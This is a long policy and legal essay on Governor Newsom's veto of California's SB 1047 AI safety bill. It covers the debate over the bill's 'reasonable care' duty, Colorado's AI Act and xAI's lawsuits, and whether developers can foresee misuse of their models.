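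That order also shows why the argument is a weak reason for a veto. If the worry is specialised biological models, legislators can add a lower threshold for them. The veto left small models as unregulated as before and blocked the rules for large ones. It would make the public safer only if the partial law would have made people so complacent that they ended up less safe than with no law, and Newsom gave no evidence of that. He also did not apply the same test to the narrow AI bills he had just signed.

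New general abilities have usually appeared in the largest models first, so tests on those models would give some warning of what cheaper ones could do a year or two later. The bill's whistleblower provision also covered models below the thresholds. It would have protected employees of a covered developer from retaliation for reporting any AI model that they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

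Supporters of the bill mostly answered that Newsom's stated reason was not his real one. Piper asked whether anyone in California believed he had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. Michael Cohen, another supporter quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that Newsom could have told the bill's author at any time that it did not go far enough. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature.

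Some later evidence bears on whether Newsom's objection to size thresholds was sincere, which is a separate question from whether it was sound. On September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, he signed SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) presented as a law of "commonsense guardrails." Like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power. He may have changed his mind, or objected less to such a threshold in a law with lighter duties, but it is hard to believe that he thought size thresholds unacceptable in themselves.

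### Too narrow and too strict

Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom had contradicted himself. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summed up Newsom's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Newsom did make both criticisms in one sentence, writing that small models might be more dangerous and that the bill might curtail useful innovation.

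Wiener's charge fails logically because the same rule can cover things it shouldn't and miss things it should. A dog law that applied only to large breeds would burden the owners of gentle Great Danes and miss vicious terriers, and someone could sensibly object to both. Newsom could have wanted a law based on danger instead of size, with lighter duties for harmless large models and some duties for dangerous small ones.

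A law that also covered small models would have to apply to small companies, university groups and people who publish open models, the groups Newsom had seemed most anxious about on September 17. SB 1047 left them almost entirely alone. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill did not apply to developers below the $100 million mark. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for the veto because it would let "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech" dominate, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that she was praising him for protecting small developers when he had just complained that the bill exempted small models.

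Mowshowitz also offered a rough test of the claim that SB 1047 threatened innovation. If the threat was serious, the share prices of companies such as Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, should have risen when a veto became more likely. He saw no substantial movement on September 17 or on the first trading day after the veto. This is limited evidence against the most dramatic predictions about the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-ups had no public share price, and a cost that mattered a lot to a few developers could be too small to affect the share price of a company as large as Microsoft. Investors might also have expected the veto before it happened.

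### High-risk settings and "basic functions"

Newsom objected that the bill did not consider whether a company was using a system in a high-risk setting, to make critical decisions or with sensitive data. Covington & Burling compared this objection to the risk-based approach of Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law. Laws of this type impose duties on the use of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and health care, where a bad decision can directly harm someone.

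A news report that Mowshowitz quoted gave the sort of case Newsom had in mind. A small model might help run an electrical grid or handle medical records, while a much larger one answers customer-service questions. This is a good argument about accidents, because a faulty small model in a grid control room could do great damage without any attacker, and SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

Newsom's argument for regulating AI by where it is deployed is much weaker for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can ask an ordinary chat assistant at home. The assistant isn't deployed in a high-risk setting, makes no critical decisions, and needs no sensitive data. A rule about settings would apply only after the attacker had the help, and attackers would ignore it. Mowshowitz made the same point about general-purpose models, which users can quickly turn to almost any function.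 Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't control those functions. SB 1047 dealt largely with weapons and cyberattacks, so his reply succeeds for most of the harms the bill covered. California could also have had both kinds of law.

Newsom made a related complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This misdescribes the enrolled text, which set no standards for functions. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties, and the model's developer would have had the same duties whatever the shop did with it. Mowshowitz overstated the point when he wrote that a developer was "in the clear" after release, since audits, annual reviews and incident reports would have continued. Newsom's complaint fits one unusual case, in which a company spends more than $100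 million training a model that can do only something harmless. Most models that expensive are general, so users can ask them to do other things.

Some opponents of SB 1047 thought regulating AI by use would be worse for business. Dean Ball, a policy writer and one of these opponents, pointed out that one of Newsom's executive orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. He feared that Western governments would extend such requirements across the economy. Rules on uses apply to anyone who uses AI, including a small clinic or a landlord, so they would probably regulate basic functions more than SB 1047 would have.

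### Evidence about where AI is heading

Newsom would not accept a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He presumably meant a study of how fast models were improving and what dangers that would bring. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of evidence-based work.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. His argument relied on the researchers' standing, but the bill itself supported a better one. The enrolled text required the state's audit rules and its guidance on preventing unreasonable risks to be consistent with guidance from the same institute Newsom had praised. It also required the agency to keep the computing thresholds in line with the scientific literature.

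Newsom still had a point about how little anyone could measure in 2024. According to the Associated Press story *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, carried by ABC News, no existing model had reached the bill's threshold, though some experts expected one to do so within a year. Legislators were therefore writing rules for models that nobody had tested, and it was reasonable to ask for a careful forecast first.

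A forecast can always be better, and Newsom did not say what finding would be enough. In a 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that if capabilities suddenly leap, a state that has waited for stronger evidence may be unprepared or no longer able to reduce the risk. By vetoing SB 1047, Newsom also gave up some of the evidence he wanted about AI's trajectory, which would have come from developers' test records and their statements to the Attorney General.

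### What Newsom did not accept from the opponents

Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He thought developers must adopt safety protocols and the state should put guardrails in place beforehand. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, or no role for California in matters of national security. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He thus rejected the argument, made by OpenAI and several members of Congress, that regulation should be left to the federal government.

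Newsom also did not repeat the California Chamber of Commerce's complaints, in its *Request for Veto* (2024), about "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault, intrusive customer checks and mandatory shutdown switches. He did not object that "reasonable care" was too vague to follow. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) had urged him to decide on the bill's actual text, because opponents had misdescribed its safety standard, its perjury clause, its shutdown requirement and the developers it covered. He avoided all four errors, but his remark about basic functions misread the bill in a different way.

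Newsom's silence on the duty of care doesn't show that he accepted it. A governor needs only enough reasons to justify a veto, and he may have given only the ones he preferred. He also promised "severe consequences for bad actors" without saying who they were. He could have meant people who misuse models, which would put him close to the chamber's view that the law should punish misuse and leave development alone. He could also have meant careless developers, which would put him close to Wiener. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the more favorable reading, calling it welcome news that Newsom shared the view that making AI dependable would take many people working out the right rules together.

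### What he set in motion the same day

Newsom announced his alternative along with the veto in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). He asked Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who led Berkeley's college of computing, to help lead work on guardrails and produce a trajectory analysis of "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". Although Newsom had just faulted the bill for concentrating on the largest models, he asked the experts to study the same group. They published their final report in June 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025).

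Newsom also signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess the threats that generative AI posed to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier developers on energy, and he told it to examine water systems in the following year and communications shortly after. SB 896 was the most direct response to the catastrophic risks he acknowledged, but it placed no safety duty on developers. Over the previous 30 days he had signed 17 bills on generative AI, including bills on deepfakes, actors' digital likenesses and labels for AI-generated content.

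Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters, because she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI start-up. Teri Olle, whose group had sponsored the bill, thought it ironic to ask the bill's outspoken critics to design the safeguards, according to a Politico article reposted by meetrajeshwar (2024), *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. Li replied that if founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the Big Tech leaders who had always had the most say. Wiener was more hopeful, saying the day after the veto in Bloomberg's *Author of Vetoed California AI Bill Says Issue ‘Not Going Away’* (2024) that the working group and Newsom's acknowledgement of catastrophic risk were "a big step forward".

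### Reported pressure on the governor

Many supporters believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill to please the technology industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the attempt to recall him. One of them was the investor Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state officials in the first half of 2024 on SB 1047 and dozens of other bills. Politico found that opponents had hired lobbying firms whose principals included people with ties to Newsom, and that Pelosi, who was close to him, had publicly opposed the bill.

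It is speculation that Newsom's contacts with industry motivated the veto. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued that he wanted to be president and could not risk alienating donors. It noted that Andreessen Horowitz had hired his confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. Catie Stewart, a former aide to Wiener, told Politico something similar about donors. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, instead suggested to KQED that people in Sacramento who could not predict the bill's effects, and who heard many industry voices calling it dangerous, might simply have thought a veto safer.

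Newsom also faced pressure to sign the bill. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures asked him to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. In a poll whose wording Ball helped write, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, although few voters had probably thought much about it. If Newsom had wanted only to please the public, he would probably have signed.

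Newsom's spokesman said the governor rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the technology industry, and his record is mixed enough to support that. In the same year, he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children over the opposition of two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He was also concerned about California's lead in AI before the heaviest lobbying over SB 1047, and was warning against over-regulation in May. Donors and lobbyists may have strengthened a view he already held, but the reporters found no record of anyone changing his mind.

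## Whether "reasonable care" is too vague to follow

Opponents of SB 1047 argued all summer that a developer could not tell in advance what the bill would require, an objection Newsom left out of his veto message. A speed limit gives drivers a number, but the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk, and they might have learned only years later, from a court, whether they had done enough.

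The objection starts with the state of testing in 2024, when researchers had not agreed on how to measure whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a pathogen, or on what score would count as dangerous. In its August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the lack of standard metrics for AI safety would cause trouble for both developers and their auditors. Safeguards were not standardized either. A company could train its model to refuse questions about viruses, screen conversations with a separate filter, or keep the most dangerous biology out of the training data. Experts could defend any of these, and a company that picked one in good faith could not know whether a judge would find it reasonable.

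Hindsight makes the problem worse. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should have paid for a precaution against a flood. About three quarters of those who did not know the outcome thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking the precaution. A jury judging an AI developer's precautions after an epidemic would also know the outcome.

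A company that doesn't know what the law requires tends to be overcautious. It may delay a release or make its model useless to honest biologists, and people outside the company won't notice what they have lost. It may also send the regulator too much paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell developers to list every conceivable risk in their filings, and cited a study of financial disclosures in which analysts made worse decisions once the volume passed a certain point. The prediction concerned a sworn certificate, which became an ordinary signed statement in August, but developers would still have had an incentive to pad it. The firm accepted that court cases would eventually settle what the bill meant, but thought the damage would come before then, in the years that mattered most for AI.

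### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Much of the letter's section on vagueness consisted of objections to wording that the legislature replaced within the month. On August 2 the bill still required a safety protocol that would "provide reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only explanation was that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. Andreessen Horowitz complained that this left open what the phrase did mean. The complaint was fair, since 60 percent and 99 percent confidence both fall short of certainty.

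Assurance describes how confident someone can be about a result, while care describes how someone behaves. Suppose a developer runs every test that outside experts recommend and fixes what it finds, but still thinks it may have missed something because the tests are crude. Most people would say it had taken reasonable care, but it might not have reasonable assurance, since nobody should be very confident in crude tests. The old wording, "reasonable assurance," therefore held developers responsible for the immaturity of the science much more than the new wording, "reasonable care," did. In his guide on thezvi, Mowshowitz called reasonable care the more relaxed standard and noted that it was already the default in common law, the law that judges build up case by case.

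Part of the objection remained after the change. The enrolled bill still banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" but did not define the term. It also kept most of a definition of artificial intelligence that Andreessen Horowitz thought might cover ordinary tools, but this hardly mattered because no duty applied until a developer had spent more than $100 million on training, which nobody spends on such tools.

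The bill's March 20 draft was more specific in some ways. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of that draft, describes a requirement to follow all "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance, the standards of standard-setting bodies, the practices of developers of comparable models, and precautions that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognised. The proposed state office would have drafted model jury instructions for suits by injured people. A developer that wrongly but in good faith judged its model safe would not have been in violation if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

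The earlier version of the bill would have given developers a checklist, though a long one whose items might contradict each other. By August the bill required them only to "consider" best practice and official guidance. This let them choose their own methods, as Anthropic had argued they should, but left them less sure that their choices would satisfy a court.

### The four factors applied to an invented developer

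The four considerations for judging a developer's care are "relevant but not conclusive" under the bill's final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces.

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a covered model with $200 million of computing power. To check for biological misuse, it tests the model on a published set of virology exam questions and pays two biologists to spend a week trying to get dangerous instructions out of it. Its three closest rivals do more. They recruit volunteers with no training in biology and compare how well they plan laboratory work with the model and with only the internet. They also repeat the trials with the model's safeguards switched off, because an attacker may find a way around them. Larkfield describes its smaller programme honestly in its protocol and follows the protocol exactly. The model scores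 below the company's own danger threshold, and Larkfield releases it.

| What a court would consider | Larkfield's position | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the safety and security protocol | Clear and honest, but built on cheap tests | Whether cheap tests were good enough for this risk |
| How faithfully the company followed it | Followed in full | Very little |
| Whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models | Inferior | How far below its rivals a company may fall, and which companies count as rivals |
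| Rigour of the company's investigation, documentation, evaluation and management of the risks | Good records, thin investigation | Whether good records make up for thin tests |

The bill did not specify how to weigh these factors. Larkfield could argue that volunteers in a study behave nothing like terrorists, so the rivals' trials predict little. The Attorney General could reply that exam questions measure knowledge, not the ability to give the practical help an attacker lacks. The comparison is also unstable with only three rivals. If two of them dropped their trials to save money, Larkfield's protocol would go from inferior to comparable without changing.

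Ordinary negligence law has a way to reason about this. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand wrote that a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the rivals' trials cost $2 million. If the possible loss is $500 million, the trials are worth running when they cut the chance of that loss by more than 0.4 percentage points ($2 million divided by $500 million). If the possible loss is a thousand deaths valued at $10 million each, or $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02 percentage points.

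The legal question is fairly clear, but Larkfield doesn't have the facts to answer it, because nobody can estimate the chance of a biological attack that precisely. The arithmetic also supports the fear of over-compliance, since almost any test looks worth the money when the possible loss is big enough.

Larkfield's exposure would depend heavily on when the state sued. If nobody had been hurt, the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction. A judge would have decided that request without a jury or the hindsight that follows a disaster, and would probably have ordered better trials. If someone had already used the model in an attack, Larkfield could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, and damages that might be far larger. The court would have had to consider whether better trials would have revealed the danger and whether a sensible company would have held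 the model back. The vagueness objection is most serious in this situation, where a company did noticeably less than its rivals and had an arguable reason. A company that had done no testing could have predicted the outcome fairly easily.

### What negligence law can and cannot supply

Supporters of the bill replied that people live with this standard every day. Surgeons, bridge engineers and drivers all owe reasonable care, and they manage to work under that duty despite difficult cases at the margin. The duty also existed without SB 1047. The Senate committee's analysis cites the section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", and the enrolled bill left that law in place. If developers could not work out what reasonable care meant, they still had that problem after the veto, and they no longer had the bill's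 four factors to help them.

This reply is strong but incomplete, because under SB 1047 the state could have sued a developer for misjudging what reasonable care required, even if the mistake had not yet hurt anyone.

The duty was also meant to become clearer over time. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including "more specific components" of the developers' duties. Mowshowitz stressed that the guidance would not have been mandatory. Andreessen Horowitz, objecting to a separate set of guidelines for open-source models, had warned that courts often use non-binding guidance to decide what is reasonable. If so, following the guidance would also have given a developer a good defence.

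The schedule was a real weakness. The duties would have applied from the start of 2025 and the large fines for imminent risks from 2026, but developers would have gone up to two years without any state guidance. Andreessen Horowitz expected the chilling effect in those early years.

The comparison with surgeons also makes standards of care in AI seem more settled than they were. A court can compare a surgeon's conduct with that of thousands of colleagues, and can consult textbooks and a century of earlier cases. In 2024 perhaps a dozen companies in the world trained models anywhere near the bill's threshold, and most of their written safety frameworks were new or unfinished. Expert witnesses would have come from those companies or from their critics. Jurors would have had no experience of training a frontier model, whereas jurors in a car accident case have usually driven a car.

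Judging a company's care by what its rivals do creates another difficulty, because a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugs lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Hand's court held the owner liable, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

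The words "relevant but not conclusive" would have let a California court do the same to AI developers. That answers the worry that a weak industry norm would become the legal standard, but it adds to the vagueness, because a developer that matched its rivals still could not be sure of avoiding liability. The legislature could have removed most of the uncertainty by making common industry practice a complete defence. But developers would then have set their own legal duty, and the ones who tested least would have lowered the standard. Some of the vagueness in SB 1047 was needed to prevent this.

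### Whether a court could have struck the duty down

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that the bill might violate the Constitution, as vague laws can, "particularly those that attach criminal penalties". This is the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the guarantee of due process. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against Colorado quotes the Supreme Court's usual test. A law fails if an ordinary person cannot tell what it prohibits, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it in a discriminatory way.

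The doctrine does apply to civil laws. In 2012 the Supreme Court used it to set aside findings by the Federal Communications Commission against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity, because the commission had changed its policy without fair warning. But the Court wrote in 1982 that it tolerates more imprecision where the penalties are civil, and in economic regulation, since businesses can be expected to study the rules before they act. Even in 2015, when it struck down part of a criminal sentencing law, it said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk", which is similar to "unreasonable risk", to real conduct.

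The August amendments removed the bill's criminal penalty, which had been the strongest basis for a constitutional challenge. The bill still imposed a civil duty of "reasonable care", a phrase courts have interpreted for well over a century, on a few companies that could afford good lawyers. A vagueness challenge to the whole duty would probably have failed.

The vagueness objection would have had a better chance if judges treated a model's answers as its developer's speech, because courts demand more precision from laws that restrict speech. One of the cases that Andreessen Horowitz cited involved such a law. A federal appeals court had found Montana's registration rule for political committees too vague because nobody could tell how much activity was too little to count.

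xAI has tried the speech and vagueness arguments against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he found the record "insufficiently developed" for him to conclude that the vagueness claim would probably succeed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that he did not rule that the law was constitutional. A duty to publish a summary is also much simpler than a duty of care. Still, the order suggests that a developer who calls an AI law too vague will have to show a judge something specific that it cannot work out.

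### Colorado's attempt

Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care for AI in May 2024, three months before California's legislature adopted the phrase. The Colorado act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, banking and medical care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Businesses that used the systems had to adopt risk management policies and assess the systems' effects every year. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act, and each violation carried a penalty of $20,000.

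Colorado's duty was easier to follow than SB 1047's in one respect. If a developer met the Colorado act's requirements and the attorney general's rules, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. SB 1047 had no such presumption.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act with stated reservations, and within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that legislators could agree only to delay the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In August 2025 Weiser, whose office would have had to enforce the duty of care, called the law "really problematic".

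xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Barnes & Thornburg lists "reasonable care" among the terms that the company called too vague, but most of the detail in the complaint concerns discrimination. xAI asked whose perception counts when the act protects a "perceived" trait, and how far back "historical discrimination" goes. It also pointed to research that catalogues dozens of competing measures of fairness. Its specific complaint about reasonable care was that nobody could say when a developer had adjusted a model enough, and it made that point in arguing that the act burdened interstate commerce. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and argued only that the act violated equal protection.

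No court has decided any of this. On April 27, with both sides' agreement, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI did not have to file that request until the state had finished writing its rules. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) shows no ruling on the request by early October.

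By then Colorado had dropped the duty. A working group of small businesses, hospitals, schools, consumer groups and investors agreed on a new framework in March, and Polis signed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 14. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that the law removes the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. From January 1, 2027, companies will instead have to tell people before using automated systems in important decisions about them, and give them more information if the decision goes against them.

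Opponents of SB 1047 can fairly say that Colorado adopted reasonable care for AI developers and abandoned it before it took effect. Polis and Weiser's doubts also carry some weight, because the law would have given Weiser more power. But people disliked the act for several reasons. Some objected to who would be held responsible: Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) reported that small businesses, schools and hospitals feared penalties for bias that originated in somebody else's open-source system. In CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*, Lisa Frizell, the Senate minority leader, said the act would have had a "chilling effect" because it signalled that the state was closed for business.

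Colorado's duty was also harder to interpret than SB 1047's, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm, while everyone agrees that an engineered epidemic is a harm. It also covered any company whose system influenced a hiring decision, far more than the handful of firms covered by SB 1047. Since the Colorado duty never took effect, nobody knows whether a developer could have followed it.

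Complaints about unclear law continued after the duty was removed. The new act applies when a system's output is a "non-de minimis factor" in a decision, which is also a question of degree. Until 2030, it gives companies a "right to cure", a chance to fix a violation before the state penalises it. In Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), Adam Burrows, an investor in the working group, said that later start-ups would also need this right because they may not know which disclosures apply to them. When Weiser proposed rules under the act, business groups objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the short time for compliance, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported.

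A right to cure might have suited SB 1047. It would be no use after a mass-casualty attack, but before any harm occurred, it would have let a company like Larkfield improve its tests after the state told it they were too weak. That would have addressed much of the complaint that developers would have to guess what "reasonable care" required.

### Whether the duty is more definite now

There is more industry practice to compare a developer against today than there was in August 2024. By the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published safety frameworks that covered biological weapons. Some states now require large developers to publish one. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice under which developers of the most capable models commit to using state-of-the-art tests and outside evaluators. Several large American developers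 signed it, but Meta refused. A company could no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know it should test for biological misuse.

The companies still set their own risk thresholds, though, and can change them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would disclose the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is a limited form of the downward pressure that critics of peer comparison had in mind.

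Federal guidance is less stable than SB 1047's drafters assumed. The bill would have required California's yearly guidance to stay consistent with that of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new priorities.

Tests also rarely give a clear yes or no. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did. Acting on that kind of doubt may be becoming standard practice among careful developers. But a court would still find it much easier to decide that a developer should have tested for biological misuse than to decide which result should have stopped the release.

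## Whether developers can foresee what others do with their models

Even if developers knew how much testing "reasonable care" required, they could object that testing cannot predict what other people will do with their models. Most of the harms listed in SB 1047 require someone else to misuse the model, such as a terrorist who wants a pathogen or a hacker who wants to shut down a power station. Opponents argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee what such people will do, so the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the tool itself.

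Andrew Ng gave this argument its best-known form in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a newsletter letter written after the Senate passed the bill in May. It distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An inspector cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng wrote that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or build motors too small for most purposes, and the public would lose dialysis machines as well as bombs.

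Ng repeated the comparison in TIME in late August, after the Assembly vote. He added that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no customer will hack into a bank, and a pencil manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech. His examples of good regulation again included action on deepfake pornography, along with federal guidance on fake product reviews. He acknowledged that some amendments had made SB 1047 "less bad", but he didn't mention the new limits on which harms counted.

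Ng's letter relied partly on two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had published *AI safety is not a model property* in AI as Normal Technology in March. They argued that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context that the model lacks. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file, may contain only an urgent deadline and an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To ensure that its model never wrote phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

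They thought biological weapons were a similar case. Much of the basic information is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be ordinary questions about biology. A model that never helped an attacker would have to refuse all help with bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more careful than the motor comparison, and it supports Ng's conclusion less than he suggested. They made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They wanted experts to keep testing models, mainly for early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. They also thought that any company hosting a model should have to monitor and report misuse, and that developers morally owed some of the cost of harmful uses because they profited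 from the good ones, though they saw no legal tool that would make developers pay it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the product or its setting, so a blanket rule for either level is unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also mentioned the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the law puts responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. It is a sensible way to choose between regulating uses and regulating models. For phishing, that is probably the email provider, whose scanner can check the link. If a model coaches someone through months of work on a pathogen, it may well be the developer, because nobody else sees the conversation. Brookings treated the choice between regulating development and regulating use as a genuine disagreement about the bill.

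### What a developer would have had to foresee

The objection combines three claims: that a developer cannot predict a particular misuse, that it cannot predict even the kind of misuse, and that it should not be held responsible for another person's crime even if it could predict it.

Nobody can predict a particular misuse of a model, such as which person will ask it about a toxin two years later, but negligence law does not require that. A court can find a landlord careless for ignoring a broken lock on the lobby door even though he could not have named the burglar, because locks are meant to prevent burglary. SB 1047 similarly used a standard of unreasonable risk, and did not require the guarantee that Ng said nobody could give.

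A developer that could not predict even the kind of misuse would have a much better excuse. Such unpredictability would have been a serious problem if the bill had covered every harm a general-purpose model might contribute to, but it covered only the short list of critical harms. The list did not include Ng's illegal pamphlet, and it included his bank hacker only if the damage was enormous. Of the three examples that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed at length (phishing, bioweapons and disinformation), only bioweapons clearly qualified.

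Legislators narrowed the list of harms over the summer. According to the Assembly committee's June analysis, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it did enough damage and a covered model had caused or "enabled" it. Under the enrolled bill, such an attack counted only if the model conducted it or gave precise instructions for it.

The objection is strongest against the bill's last category, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, because a developer cannot design a test for an unnamed harm. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047*, a supporter's post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether fraud with cloned voices might count once the losses reached $500 million. Another replied that a model used for that would probably cost too little to train for the bill to cover it. That answer works for specialised voice software, but not for a $100 million general model that can also imitate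 voices. The legislature could have met the objection by deleting the category, as Anthropic had asked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also raises the problem that a developer may know someone will try to make a weapon with its model, yet be unable to tell that person from a graduate student who asks the same questions. The bill dealt with this by requiring reasonable safeguards, and a court deciding what was reasonable would have had to weigh the harm of refusing every biology student. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an analyst who can review hundreds of queries from one account has a far easier job than a model that must judge each query as it arrives. A company that runs its own model can review queries this way, whereas one that has published the weights cannot see what people ask.

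Ng also raised jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. He was right that no developer knew how to stop them. Mowshowitz replied in his guide on thezvi that developers should therefore test their models on the assumption that some users will jailbreak them. Jailbreaks are highly foreseeable because the weakness is so well known.

### Answering for another person's crime

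Ordinary tort law doesn't automatically excuse a person who made a crime easier, even though it may seem unfair to blame a company for what a terrorist does. The Supreme Court of California has quoted a rule on this from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. If someone's conduct is negligent because of the likelihood that a third person will act in a certain way, the third person's act does not prevent liability, even if it is a crime.

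The harder question is usually whether the defendant owed the injured people any duty. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction crew left a bulldozer unlocked on a hilltop overnight. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and jumped off, and it ran downhill into a house and injured the people inside. The owners relied on a 1954 decision that a driver who leaves the key in a parked car normally has no duty to protect people on the road from a thief's bad driving. The Supreme Court of California rejected the comparison because a bulldozer attracts meddlers and can do great damage when nobody on it knows how to stop it.

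Ng's motor resembles the parked car because motors are so common that one more in the wrong hands adds little danger. A frontier model is closer to the bulldozer if it lets an untrained person do great harm he otherwise could not. The analogy is imperfect because the young men did not mean to hurt anyone, and a court might be more reluctant to make a company pay for a deliberate massacre. But the Restatement's rule applies to deliberate crimes too.

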